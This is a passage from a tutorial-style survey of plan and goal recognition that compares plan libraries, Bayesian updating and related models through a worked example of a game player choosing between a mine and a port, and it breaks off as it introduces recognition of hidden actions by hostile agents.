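# Plan and goal recognition from observed behaviour: plan libraries, Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models and POMDPs compared

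## What a recogniser sees and what it infers

Plan and goal recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to do from a record of its behaviour. It is a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in psychology. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) lists applications in help systems for UNIX users, tutoring programs, story understanding, speech translation and the military analysis of enemy ships and aircraft. Games are another large group of applications. A computer-controlled opponent defends better if it can tell which base a player means to attack, and a computer-controlled companion can help without asking where the player is going.

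The *actor* is the agent under observation, which may be a human player, a program or a robot. The *observer*, or recogniser, is the system that tries to infer the actor's goal or plan. It starts with a list of *candidate goals* and receives an *observation sequence*, the ordered actions or states that its sensors have picked up. *GRAML* (2025), a paper on goal recognition by machine learning, formally defines the problem as a description of the states and actions open to the actor, a set of goals, and a sequence of state-action pairs. The output is the goal that "best explains" the sequence, and methods differ mainly in what they count as the best explanation.

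Somebody has to list the candidate goals and decide how specific they should be. *SLIM* (2017), a paper on a plan recognition algorithm, gives the example of a person working in a kitchen, whose goal could be described as "baking", "baking a cake" or "baking a chocolate cake". If the list has nothing more specific than "baking", the recogniser cannot return "baking a chocolate cake", even when it observes the person using chocolate.

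### Activities, goals and plans

For years researchers called several different problems "plan recognition". *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), separates these problems by their inputs and outputs.

*Activity recognition* labels each stretch of a series of sensor readings, and the hard part is that the readings are noisy. The tutorial's example from video games is a system that Kennard Laviers and colleagues built in 2009 for Rush 2008, a simulation of American football. It used a support vector machine, a standard kind of trained classifier, to identify the defence's play early on from the players' positions as they moved. The attacking side could then switch to a better play.

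*Goal recognition* takes an ordered sequence of discrete symbols, such as "built barracks" or "sent scout north", and returns a goal, perhaps with a probability. In a strategy game, the input might be the log of a player's orders and the output "wants the northern base". The log is ambiguous because barracks are useful for attacking any base and for defending one's own.

*Plan recognition* takes the same kind of input but returns a structure that shows which tasks the actor has finished, which are still to come, and usually the goal they all serve. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka built such a recogniser in 2005 and applied it to RoboCup, the robot football competition. It could identify both a robot's current position in its plan and the path through the plan that had led there.

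Mirsky and colleagues define each task as seeking a probability given the observation sequence *o*. Activity recognition seeks P(a | o) for an activity *a*, goal recognition P(G | o) for a goal *G*, and plan recognition P(π | o) for a complete plan π. An observer usually learns more from a plan than from a goal. A companion character that knows only that the player wants to reach the port can go there and wait. If it also knows which road the player will take, it can clear the bandits off that road first.

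Researchers use these names more loosely than the definitions suggest. The best-known work under the title "plan recognition as planning", which later sections take up, at first recognised only goals, as the tutorial points out. "Intent recognition" is even less consistent. Mirsky and colleagues advise against the term altogether ("Nothing good comes from it"), because some philosophers treat an intention as a commitment to carry out a plan, others treat it as a belief about what one's actions will bring about, and soldiers use "intent" for what the senior officer wanted to happen. In *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (2019), Freedman and Zilberstein tried to clarify the term by giving each task its own question, namely what the agent is doing overall (plan), what it is doing at the moment (activity), and why (intent). But they grant that most work on the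 "why" question returns a set of goal conditions, which makes it goal recognition, while some predicts the next action or state instead, so readers still have to check what a given system outputs.

### What reaches the observer

A sensor turns the actor's behaviour into the observation sequence. Mirsky and colleagues describe it as a mapping from actions or states to observation symbols. The mapping can be perfect when the recogniser runs inside a game, but it is less reliable for a robot with a camera or a player whose view is limited by the fog of war.

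An observation is *missing* when the actor did something that the sequence doesn't record. The observer may have "blinked", in Freedman and Zilberstein's phrase, or have no sensor for that kind of action, or be working from a written account that keeps only the key moments. A workable definition of a match between plan and evidence has to allow for such gaps. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) counts a plan as satisfying the observations if it contains every observed action in the observed order, whatever else happens in between. In one of the paper's tests, the recogniser had to identify which of 20 words an actor was spelling with lettered blocks. An average of 1.13 words tied for most likely when every action was observed, 2.23 when half were, and 6 when a tenth were. With an optimal planner behind the recogniser, the true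 word was always among those tied.

*Noisy* observations are entries for things that never happened, or wrong entries for things that did. One spurious "walked west" is enough to spoil a strict matching test, because only plans with a pointless detour west still fit. In *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016), Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea loosened the test by adding two penalties to each plan's ordinary cost, one for missing observations and one for noisy ones, and looking for plans with a low total. They found that this improved goal recognition in most of their test domains when the observations were unreliable.

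Observation is *partial* when the sensor can never detect some of what happens, whereas gaps and errors are accidental. Suppose the observer sees a player's position but never the player's bag. Buying a rope and buying a lantern then both appear as "entered the shop", and closer watching won't distinguish them. Many papers also use "partial observability" for a sequence with actions missing. In the name "partially observable Markov decision process" (POMDP), the partial view is the actor's. An observer may see everything a player does, even when the player doesn't know that the gate ahead is locked.

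It also matters when the observer answers. *Online* recognition gives a new answer after each observation, while the actor is still acting. *Offline* recognition waits for the whole sequence. Laviers and colleagues, writing about team games, class predicting a player's next pass and recognising a team's current strategy as online tasks. They class reviewing an opponent's habits as offline, and their paper opens with a goalkeeper who studied a penalty taker's past kicks on an iPod, noticed a preference for the left, and saved the shot.

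In a mixed case, the observer uses later evidence to revise its view of an earlier moment. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested people's judgements with and without such evidence. In one experiment, participants watched an animated figure move through a maze until the film paused, then rated how likely each marked goal was at that point. In another, they saw a longer stretch of the path and rated the goals for a point the figure had already passed. The two judgements can differ because a turn at step eleven can change how the observer interprets step seven.

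### From one best guess to probabilities

The modern problem dates from *The plan recognition problem* (1978), in which Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson asked how an observer of a sequence of actions infers the actor's goal and a plan structure that connects the actions. They intended their program, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory and based it on experiments with people. In Blaylock's account, participants read a description of someone's actions, stopping at intervals to summarise what the person was doing. Even when the evidence was thoroughly ambiguous, they gave a single hypothesis, sometimes a sketchy one like "John is getting something to eat", and replaced it when a later action ruled it out.

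BELIEVER worked the same way. It matched each new action against an expected plan, a graph of which actions make which others possible, and rejected the hypothesis when an action broke one of the required relations. It then had to choose a revised hypothesis from a set of possible ones, but Schmidt and colleagues neither defined nor implemented a method for doing so. Most later systems instead keep many hypotheses at once and eliminate some as evidence comes in. This is less like what the participants did, but it avoids the unsolved step of choosing a revised hypothesis.

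Henry Kautz and James Allen formulated the problem in logic in "Generalized Plan Recognition" (1986). Their observer has a *plan library*, which describes the ways to pursue each goal, and assumes that the library is complete, so that whatever the actor does is part of some plan in it. Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991) gives an example with four activities. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods; robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank; cashing a cheque involves going to the bank; hiking involves going to the woods. An observer who sees someone get a gun can conclude only that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. If the same person then goes to the bank, two explanations remain, a robbery or a hunting trip with a cheque to cash on the way. Kautz's rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest separate goals,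 so the observer concludes that it is a robbery. When several explanations tie for the fewest goals, the observer may conclude only what they have in common.

The verdict is hard to accept, even though a preference for simplicity is reasonable. In most places where people own hunting rifles, far more of them cash cheques than rob banks, and the rule cannot account for this. Kautz saw the problem and said that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can represent some plans as more likely than others before any evidence arrives.

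The tool for doing so is Bayes' rule. For a goal *G* and an observation sequence *O*,

P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G).

P(G) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the evidence. P(O | G) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an actor with this goal would produce these observations. The observer multiplies the two, then divides by the sum of the same products over all candidate goals, to get the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the evidence. The likelihoods affect the result only through their ratios, so an action that is rare under every goal can still be strong evidence if it is much rarer under some goals than under others.

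The division forces the posteriors to add up to one across the list of candidate goals, so if the actor's real goal is not on the list, the probability all goes to wrong candidates. Freedman and Zilberstein note that it is much harder for a recogniser to establish that no hypothesis fits than for a planner to establish that a problem has no solution, because a distribution over hypotheses only compares them with one another.

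Priors are often easy to set, or at least to fudge, and many experiments simply make all goals equally likely. The likelihood is harder to specify. Ramírez and Geffner call defining it the challenge of the whole formulation, and the families of model in the following sections differ mainly in how they obtain it. Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier systems and found that some took the probability of each action under each goal as given, while others estimated it from a large set of recorded behaviour. Their own method derives it by assuming that actors plan more or less rationally, which requires no recordings but fails if the actor does not plan that way.

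### The bridge example

A small example will help compare the models. A player in an adventure game starts in a town and wants to reach either the mine or the port. The observer gives each goal a prior of 0.5. The mine is to the north, on the near side of a bridge. The player can reach the port by a short route over the bridge or a long route along an eastern road. The observer has the full map and knows that the bridge is closed today, but the player can find this out only by getting close enough to see it.

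The player buys a rope, walks north, turns back before reaching the mine, at a spot from which the bridge is in view, and then walks east. The observer misses nothing and mishears nothing, so its observation sequence is rope, north, east, with the walk back counted as part of the walk east. All the models share these stipulated likelihoods:

| Observation | If the goal is the mine | If the goal is the port |
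|---|---|---|
| Buys a rope | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Walks north | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Walks east | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A rope is more useful in a mine than in a port. A player heading for the mine nearly always walks north, and the 0.1 probability of walking east allows for mistakes. A player heading for the port may take either road.

The rope is simple to deal with. For the mine the product of prior and likelihood is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, for the port 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and dividing each by their sum of 0.40 gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. For the later steps an online observer can use the posterior so far as its new prior:

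P(G | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | G, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) × P(G | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁).

This is still exact, but the likelihood now depends on everything the player has done so far, and the table has no entries for that. It gives one figure for walking east, whether the player has just left the shop or has just come within sight of a closed bridge. The models differ in whether they use that figure regardless or replace it with something that takes the player's history into account.

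Kautz's rule doesn't need the numbers. Suppose the library has one plan for the mine and one for each road to the port, and that a rope can belong to any of them. No single plan contains both the walk north and the walk east, so the smallest explanation has two plans. One must be the trip to the port by the eastern road, because nothing else accounts for the walk east. The other could be the mine or the port by the bridge. The observer can therefore conclude that the player is on a trip to the port, but not whether the player wanted the port from the start. This conclusion depends on which plans the library contains. If it also included the plan "try the bridge and go round if it is shut", that one plan would cover all three actions, and the observer could conclude that the port was the goal throughout.

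The turn may reflect a *change of goal*, if the player set out for the mine and then decided on the port. It may reflect a *discovery*, if the player wanted the port all along, took the short way, saw that the bridge was shut and went round. Or it may be a *mistake*, if the player still wants the mine but has taken the wrong road and will soon turn back. Baker and colleagues begin with a similar puzzle, in which a woman walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. They suggest that she may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be off to the next thing. They do not list discovery, and the models they test could not represent it, because those models assume that the actor sees the whole environment from the start.

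A companion character has to choose between these explanations while the player is still on the road. It should head for the port if the player has changed goals or discovered that the bridge is shut, but stay near the mine if the player has made a mistake.

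## What the observer must assume about the observed agent

In the bridge example, the observer sees every action but still cannot tell whether the player changed goals, discovered that the bridge was shut or took a wrong turn. To choose between these explanations, it also needs to know how this player chooses actions to reach a goal, which it cannot infer from the actions alone, however many it observes.

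### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Every action depends on what the actor wants and how the actor decides, and the observer can see neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model these as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function represents the goal by giving a score to every action in every situation. The planner is the decision procedure, including its skill and biases. It takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, which determines what the actor does in each situation. The observer sees some or all of the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

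Their first theorem is that for every reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. The proof uses a planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. In the bridge example, that would be a player who buys a rope, walks north and then walks east no matter what they want, so they might want anything. More plausible planners also fit the observed actions. A capable player who doesn't know about the bridge could want the port, and a player with a poor sense of direction could want the mine.

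More observations don't remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, so that it can predict every action in advance, and every reward function still fits. In terms of Bayes' rule, the trouble is in the likelihood, which is an average over planners *p*:

P(O | G) = Σₚ P(O | G, p) × P(p).

The likelihood is undefined without a prior P(p) over the planners p that the agent might use to decide. A recogniser that seems to have no such prior usually assigns all the probability to one planner.

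The natural response is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair, and some very odd pairs count as simple on this measure. One describes an agent that has no goals and just follows the policy. Another describes an agent that is rewarded for each action the policy prescribes and always takes the rewarded action. Either needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, and no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy it has to generate.

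Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the reversed planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The program is barely longer, but it now describes a player who dreads the port and is good at ending up there, instead of a capable player who wants to reach it.

These arguments are not equally strong. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the odd ones. Their grounds are qualitative, such as the detail needed to describe human biases, including why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. But a sensible pair could contain all that detail and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour that is itself complicated. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. If the two minus signs add four bits, a prior that halves with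 each bit makes the reversed pair sixteen times less probable, but the four bits depend on the programming language, and the difference could disappear in another language.

All the pairs that fit the whole policy predict the same next action, so an observer can predict what the player will do without knowing which pair is right. A companion character does need to know, because helping a player who dreads the port means keeping them away from it.

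Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from choices. They show that choices do not uniquely determine preferences, even when the observer has settled on a planner. With ten situations and four actions in each, a policy contains 30 free numbers, while by their count the preferences, beliefs and patience behind it contain 431. Under the planner that both fields commonly assume, an observer who knows the complete policy can infer only how much better the actor rates one action than another in the same situation. Adding a bonus to the reward for arriving at certain places and a matching penalty for leaving them, suitably discounted, would not change the actor's behaviour. But the two reward functions can lead to different predictions once the environment changes, for instance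 when a bridge closes.

Rawat and Rust list conditions that close this gap. An observer who knows the actor's beliefs and patience, and the reward for one action in each situation, can recover the remaining rewards. Watching the same actor in two sufficiently different environments can also recover the rewards, up to a constant. A goal recogniser avoids most of the difficulty by starting with a list of goals whose rewards are already specified. But Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even with such a list and a second environment, because an observer who assumes a strange enough planner can fit any goal on the list to the actor's behaviour in every environment.

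### How far modest assumptions go

In practice nobody considers every conceivable planner. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) accept the impossibility result and ask how little an observer can assume and still infer what an actor wants. They first assume that the actor plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the reversed pair, so they also assume either that the actor is close to optimal or that the observer has already watched it do some tasks whose rewards are known. A game could meet the second condition with opening quests that set the player's destination.

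Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated actors in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some actors were optimal and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner and then inferred the rewards. They scored each result by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal agent would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

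Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards scored 89.5 per cent on average, and assuming only that the actor was close to optimal scored about 85 per cent. Training the network on the assumption that the actor was perfectly optimal scored 67 per cent, and assuming one particular kind of noisy actor scored 80 per cent. With neither the near-optimality assumption nor known rewards, the score fell to roughly zero, which is broadly consistent with the impossibility result. In one of the worst mismatches, a network trained to assume an optimal actor scored 8.5 per cent on a noisy one.

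So modest assumptions were enough here, at least in a simulated maze with no people in it. But when the actor was optimal, the learned planners scored about 86 per cent, against 98 for an observer with an exact model of the actor's planning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still describes inference from behaviour as brittle when the assumed planner is wrong, and recommends the same remedy of collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards. Most goal recognisers assume a planner instead of learning one, and they also assume several other things about the actor.

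### Whether the actor minds being watched

Mirsky and colleagues distinguish three relationships between actor and observer. In *keyhole recognition* the actor is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In *intended recognition* the actor chooses its actions so that its goal is easy to infer. In *adversarial recognition* the actor is hostile to the inference and may hide its goal or pretend to have another.

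In the bridge example, the first two observations, buying a rope and walking north, raise the probability of the mine to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05), or 0.84, under the stipulated likelihoods. Those likelihoods suit a keyhole actor. If a player bound for the port instead knows about the observer and copies a mine-bound player exactly, the likelihoods under the two goals are equal, and an observer that knows this stays at 0.5. A player who wanted the companion to recognise the port as the goal would take the eastern road at once, since walking east is five times as likely for the port as for the mine. A walk north by a player who wants the goal recognised is therefore stronger evidence for the mine than the table's likelihoods imply.

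The actor in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models the observer as a goal recogniser to make its own plans easier to read. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) pits a deceptive actor against a neural network that learns from one encounter to the next, because classical recognisers treat each episode separately and expect near-optimal behaviour. Keyhole recognition is still a common restriction. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) keeps to it, even though its observer can act to gather information, and leaves actors that respond to the observer for later work.

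### How well the actor chooses

An *optimal* actor follows only plans of the lowest possible cost. A *cost-sensitive* actor favours cheaper plans but sometimes follows a dearer one. A *noisily rational* actor does the same according to a formula:

P(a | G) = exp(−β C(a, G)) / Σₐ′ exp(−β C(a′, G)).

C(a, G) is the cost of the best plan for goal *G* that starts with action *a*, and the sum runs over the actions open to the actor. β sets how reliably the actor picks the lower-cost option. When β is zero, the actor chooses at random, and as β grows, its choices approach the optimal ones. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version of this formula in which the cost depends on where the actor believes it is.

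Suppose one path to a goal takes 10 steps and another takes 12, and a player sets off on the longer one. If the observer assumes optimal choice, the likelihood is zero and it permanently rules out the goal. If it assumes only that the player is sensitive to cost, the goal becomes less probable, but the assumption doesn't determine by how much. If it assumes noisy rationality, the likelihood is 0.12 when β is 1 and 0.45 when β is 0.1. The observer seldom knows β, and the choice between two paths depends only on β multiplied by the difference in cost. In the bridge table, a port-bound player takes each road with probability 0.5, which could mean that the roads seem equally long or that the player ignores length.

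The noise can also represent either error or hidden preference. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula for an actor that never errs but has passing preferences the observer cannot see, such as a liking for the sea view. A companion that treats these preferences as errors will keep steering the player back to a road they chose to leave.

Neither reading covers systematic error. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer that allows only for random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

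### Whether the actor knows what the observer knows

Many recognisers assume a *shared model*, in which the actor has the same map, costs and knowledge of what each action does as the observer. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, point out that this is convenient because the observer can simply ask, "If I were performing those actions, what would I be trying to achieve?"

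In the bridge example, the observer knows that the bridge is shut. If it assumes that the player knows this too, a player heading for the port has no reason to walk north. If it also assumes that the player chooses optimally, the walk north leads it to rule out the port at the second observation. If the player did want the port, the observer has ruled out the correct goal before the player gets near the bridge.

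Without the assumption, the observer must infer the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how behaviour only partly reveals an actor's model of the world, which limits what an observer can predict when circumstances change. Inferring beliefs is easier when the goal is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used this to infer what they believed about their chances with each direction of serve. When goals and beliefs are both in doubt, the observer needs assumptions about both, which POMDP-based models supply.

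### How many goals, and for how long

A recogniser that assumes a *single goal* treats every observed action as serving one of its candidate goals. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) builds this assumption into its problem definition by requiring the candidate goals to be mutually exclusive. If the player has errands at both the mine and the port, both hypotheses are true, but their probabilities must add up to one, so evidence for either errand counts against the other.

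The observer could list combinations of goals as extra candidates, but ten goals have 1,023 non-empty combinations. Masters and Vered add that an unordered set of goals can arguably count as one compound goal, but an ordered series cannot. Plan libraries handle some of these cases, including actors that switch back and forth between tasks, but in 2026 Mirsky and colleagues still list the pursuit of several goals among the field's open challenges.

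A *fixed goal* stays the same for the whole observation sequence. If the player gives up on the mine at the turn and heads for the port, an observer who assumes a fixed goal still counts the rope and the walk north as evidence for the mine. A hidden Markov model can let the goal change at any step.

An actor can also keep its goal but change how it decides. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, ask whether each modelling method allows for an actor that adapts to what it has seen. A player who has found the bridge shut once may take the eastern road on every later trip to the port. A recogniser that assumes the player's way of choosing is fixed will misjudge those trips, even though the goal hasn't changed. Albrecht and Stone also ask whether the observer knows which facts the actor takes into account. If the observer doesn't know and can't work this out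 from past behaviour, its predictions can be very unreliable.

### Known goals and priors

Newer methods still assume that the actor's real goal is on the list of candidates. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines the problem with a finite list that contains the true goal. If the player in the bridge example only wanted to look at the bridge, the observer would still have to choose between the mine and the port.

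Masters and Vered found it ambiguous to say that all goals are equally likely. This can mean that the priors are equal at the first step and change as evidence arrives, or that they stay equal throughout. The difference matters if the observer combines priors and likelihoods incorrectly. In the bridge example, the correct probability of the mine after the rope and the walk north is 0.84. If the observer keeps the prior at 0.5 but uses only the latest observation, it gets 0.64. If it updates the prior after the rope and then applies the likelihood of both observations together, it counts the rope twice and gets 0.94.

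### What authors leave unstated

Masters and Vered examined work by regular contributors to model-based goal recognition, in which the observer generates plans or landmarks (facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include) from a description of the environment. They covered this approach from its beginnings around 2009 and left out plan libraries and recognisers learned from data. They identified 20 assumptions about the environment, the goals, the observations and the agents. When a paper did not state an assumption, they inferred it from the definitions and test domains and marked it as inferred.

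By default, the observer assumes that the world has discrete states, changes only when the actor does something, and responds predictably. There is one actor, who pursues a single unchanging goal, prefers more efficient plans, shares the observer's model and ignores being watched. The observer may miss some actions but records none incorrectly, and processes them after the event. All goals start out equally likely.

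New methods tend to start close to these defaults, and later papers relax them one or two at a time. Ramírez and Geffner's first planning-based recogniser (2009) kept almost all of them, their 2010 version allowed for suboptimal actors, and Sohrabi and colleagues allowed for false observations in 2016. Some defaults have attracted much less attention. Baker and colleagues explored changing goals as early as 2005, but in 2021 Masters and Vered found no other model in their sample that explicitly handled them.

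Masters and Vered also list terms that researchers use in more than one sense. "Noise" can mean false observations or suboptimal behaviour that really happened. If a sensor wrongly reports that the player walked west, the observer should discount the report. If the player did walk west, the detour is evidence about how well the player plans, or about a goal that lies to the west. They recommend keeping "noise" for false observations, because a researcher who has dealt with one problem may otherwise believe they have dealt with both.

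"Rational" is also ambiguous. Some authors use it to mean strictly optimal, and others to mean cost-sensitive, the sense that Masters and Vered prefer. In either case, the observer usually applies its own costs to the actor's behaviour. A player who takes a longer route to avoid wolves is behaving sensibly but looks irrational to an observer whose map records only distances. Such an observer would also misjudge a deceptive actor that takes a longer route to hide its goal.

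Families outside the survey replace rationality with a different assumption. A plan library needs no costs, because the observer assumes that the actor follows one of the stored plans. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) notes that in one strict formulation the library has to explain every observed action, so a single stray action makes recognition fail. Each family's default assumptions are below, though individual systems depart from them. All six normally assume a keyhole actor and a known list of goals.

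| Family | How the actor chooses | What the actor knows | Goals at one time | Can the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan libraries | Follows a stored plan | The same plans as the observer | One or several | No |
| Bayesian networks | By probabilities that a designer sets or estimates | Not modelled unless the designer adds it | One or several | No |
| Hidden Markov models | By probabilities tied to the current hidden state | Not modelled | One | Yes |
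| Recognition by planning | Optimally, cost-sensitively or with noisy rationality | Everything in the observer's model | One | No |
| POMDPs | Rationally or noisily so, given its beliefs | How the world works, but not its full current state | One | No |
| Learned recognisers | Like the actors in the training data | Whatever those actors knew | One | Usually not |

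## Probabilistic plan libraries

Kautz and Allen's observer used logic alone to match an actor's behaviour to the plans in its library. Later researchers added probabilities, and many of them wrote the library as a grammar.

### The library as a grammar

Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, define a plan library as a set of basic actions, a set of complex actions, a subset of the complex actions that can serve as goals, and a set of rules. The observer sees only basic actions. A rule has the form A → α : φ, where A is a complex action, α lists its steps, and φ lists the pairs of steps that must happen in a particular order. A step can itself be a complex action with its own rules, much as a grammar divides a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then divides each phrase further, down to individual words.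 Basic actions correspond to the words, and a completed goal corresponds to the sentence.

When a goal has several rules, each rule is a *method*, or one way of reaching the goal. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first appeared in 1999) uses the example of a space station operator who needs more power and can either generate more or use less. The first method is to open panel 1 and start a generator. The second is to open panel 2 and then shut off two experiments in either order.

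Each rule in an ordinary grammar fixes the order of its parts, so a designer would have to write a separate rule for every order that the plan allows. Three unordered steps would need six rules, and five would need 120. Geib and colleagues avoid this by treating steps as unordered unless φ constrains their order.

Recognition now resembles *parsing*, the task of working out which rules produced a sentence. A parser builds a tree with the sentence at the top and its words at the bottom, while a plan recogniser builds one with a goal at the top and the observed actions at the bottom. Any branch without an action yet is a step still to come. But standard parsers are designed for one complete sentence at a time, and people often switch between unfinished plans. Geib and colleagues give the example of someone who looks after a small child, does the laundry and cleans the kitchen all at once. The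 observer sees actions from all three plans mixed together. Earlier work with probabilistic grammars, including the state-dependent kind covered in the next section, did not handle this mixing.

### From pending sets to probabilities

Goldman and colleagues modelled how an actor carries out plans. Geib and Goldman turned the model into a recogniser called PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker), which later researchers used as the baseline to improve on.

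In this model, the actor first adopts a set of goals and picks a method for each. These choices determine the *pending set*, which contains every action the actor could take next. The actor picks an action from the set and performs it. That action leaves the set, any steps that were waiting for it join the set, and the actor picks again. An operator who wants to use less power and warm the cabin starts with two pending actions, opening panel 2 and checking the temperature. Once the panel is open, the pending set contains the two experiments and the temperature check. The model lets the operator start one plan before finishing the other, so interleaved plans need no special treatment.

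The recogniser works backwards. It builds every explanation that could have produced the observed actions, where an explanation specifies the goals, the methods and which action served which plan. It then gives each explanation *E* a weight:

W(E) = ∏ P(g) × ∏ P(m) × ∏ₜ 1/|Sₜ|.

The first product multiplies the priors of the goals in the explanation. The second multiplies the probabilities of the methods the actor chose for those goals. In the third, Sₜ is the pending set just before action *t*. An actor with four pending actions has a one in four chance of picking the one the observer saw. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations.

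In *On plan recognition and parsing*, Maraist, Geib and Goldman give nearly the same formula, but they count the grammar rules the actor could apply next instead of the pending actions. Goldman and colleagues' published figures also include a factor of one minus the prior for each goal the actor did not adopt. All of them assume for simplicity that the actor is equally likely to pick any available option, but the method does not require this. The priors can also depend on the situation. For example, the operator is more likely to want power before a spacewalk, and a badly wounded player is more likely to be looking for a healer.

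Because the pending set includes actions that the actor could have taken but didn't, the observer can learn from those omissions. Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and starts the generator. These actions could complete a plan for more power or begin a plan for more oxygen, whose remaining step is to start the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues' model gives each goal a probability of 0.64. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because the operator may want both. After the operator checks the temperature, the probabilities are 0.74 for power and 0.48 for oxygen. After the operator turns up the thermostat, they are 0.83 and 0.31. The probability of oxygen falls each time because the operator could have started the oxygen generator but did something else.

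The strength of the evidence that an unperformed action gives against a goal depends on how the actor chooses among pending actions. If a player always finishes one quest before starting the next, the second quest's actions stay pending for a long time, and an observer that assumes every pending action is equally likely to be chosen will wrongly conclude that the player doesn't intend to do the second quest.

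The model also allows for an observer that acts. Goldman and colleagues consider two plans that share a first step, one consisting of *a*, *b* and *c* and the other of *a*, *d* and *e*. After the actor does *a*, each plan has a probability of 0.67. If the actor then does *b*, the first plan becomes certain and the second falls to 0.33. If the observer does *b* instead, both probabilities stay at 0.67, because the observer's action isn't evidence of what the actor wants. It still makes *c* possible, so *c* joins the pending set. A companion character that opens doors for the player needs this distinction to avoid treating its own help as confirmation of its guess about the player's plan.

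### The bridge example with a plan library

A small library for the bridge example has three rules:

- Mine → rope, north, dig, with the rope and the walk north both before the digging
- Port → north, cross, in that order
- Port → east

The likelihoods no longer come from the stipulated table. It gave a port-bound player a 0.2 chance of buying a rope, but neither plan for the port includes buying one, so that chance is now zero. Only the table's 0.5 probability that a port-bound player takes each road still applies. The priors of 0.5 are now the chances that the player adopts each goal, independently of the other, and the player adopts each goal at most once.

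The rope settles the mine at once, since no other plan includes it. After the rope and the walk north, three explanations remain:

| Goals and methods | Priors and method choice | Chance of the picks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 1/2 × 1 | 0.125 |
| Mine, and port by the bridge | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1/2 × 1 | 0.0625 |
| Mine, and port by the eastern road | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1/3 × 1/2 | 0.0208 |

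In the middle row the walk north serves both plans, so it appears in the pending set only once. The two explanations that include the port together have a weight of 0.0833 out of a total of 0.2083, so the port's probability is 0.4. It has dropped from 0.5 because a player who also meant to take the eastern road might have done so by now.

Then the player walks east. Only the third explanation has that action in its pending set, so the other two are eliminated. Digging is also in the set, so the third explanation's weight is halved to 0.0104. The recogniser now assigns probability 1 to this explanation, in which the player wants both the mine and the port, has already finished the port plan, and will go back to dig, so the companion should wait at the mine.

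This certainty has little to do with the evidence. An explanation with a weight of about one in a hundred gets a posterior of one because it is the only one available, as no stored plan contains a detour. Any nonzero priors would give the same answer. The recogniser also has no explanations in which the agent changes goal, discovers something or makes a mistake.

A designer can repair the library for this case by adding a third method for reaching the port, walking north and then east, that is as likely as each of the others, and a 0.2 chance that a player buys a rope for its own sake. It is now possible that the player wants only the port, and the recogniser gives that explanation a probability of 0.23. The remaining 0.77 still goes to explanations that include the mine. This repair only works if the designer anticipates the detour.

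### Missed actions and abandoned goals

The model so far assumes that the observer sees everything. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) drops this assumption for actors who hide their actions. Its example is a computer intruder whose plans all begin with scanning the target and breaking in. In one plan, the intruder then gains full control, steals data and cleans up the traces. In another, the intruder defaces a web page and then cleans up.

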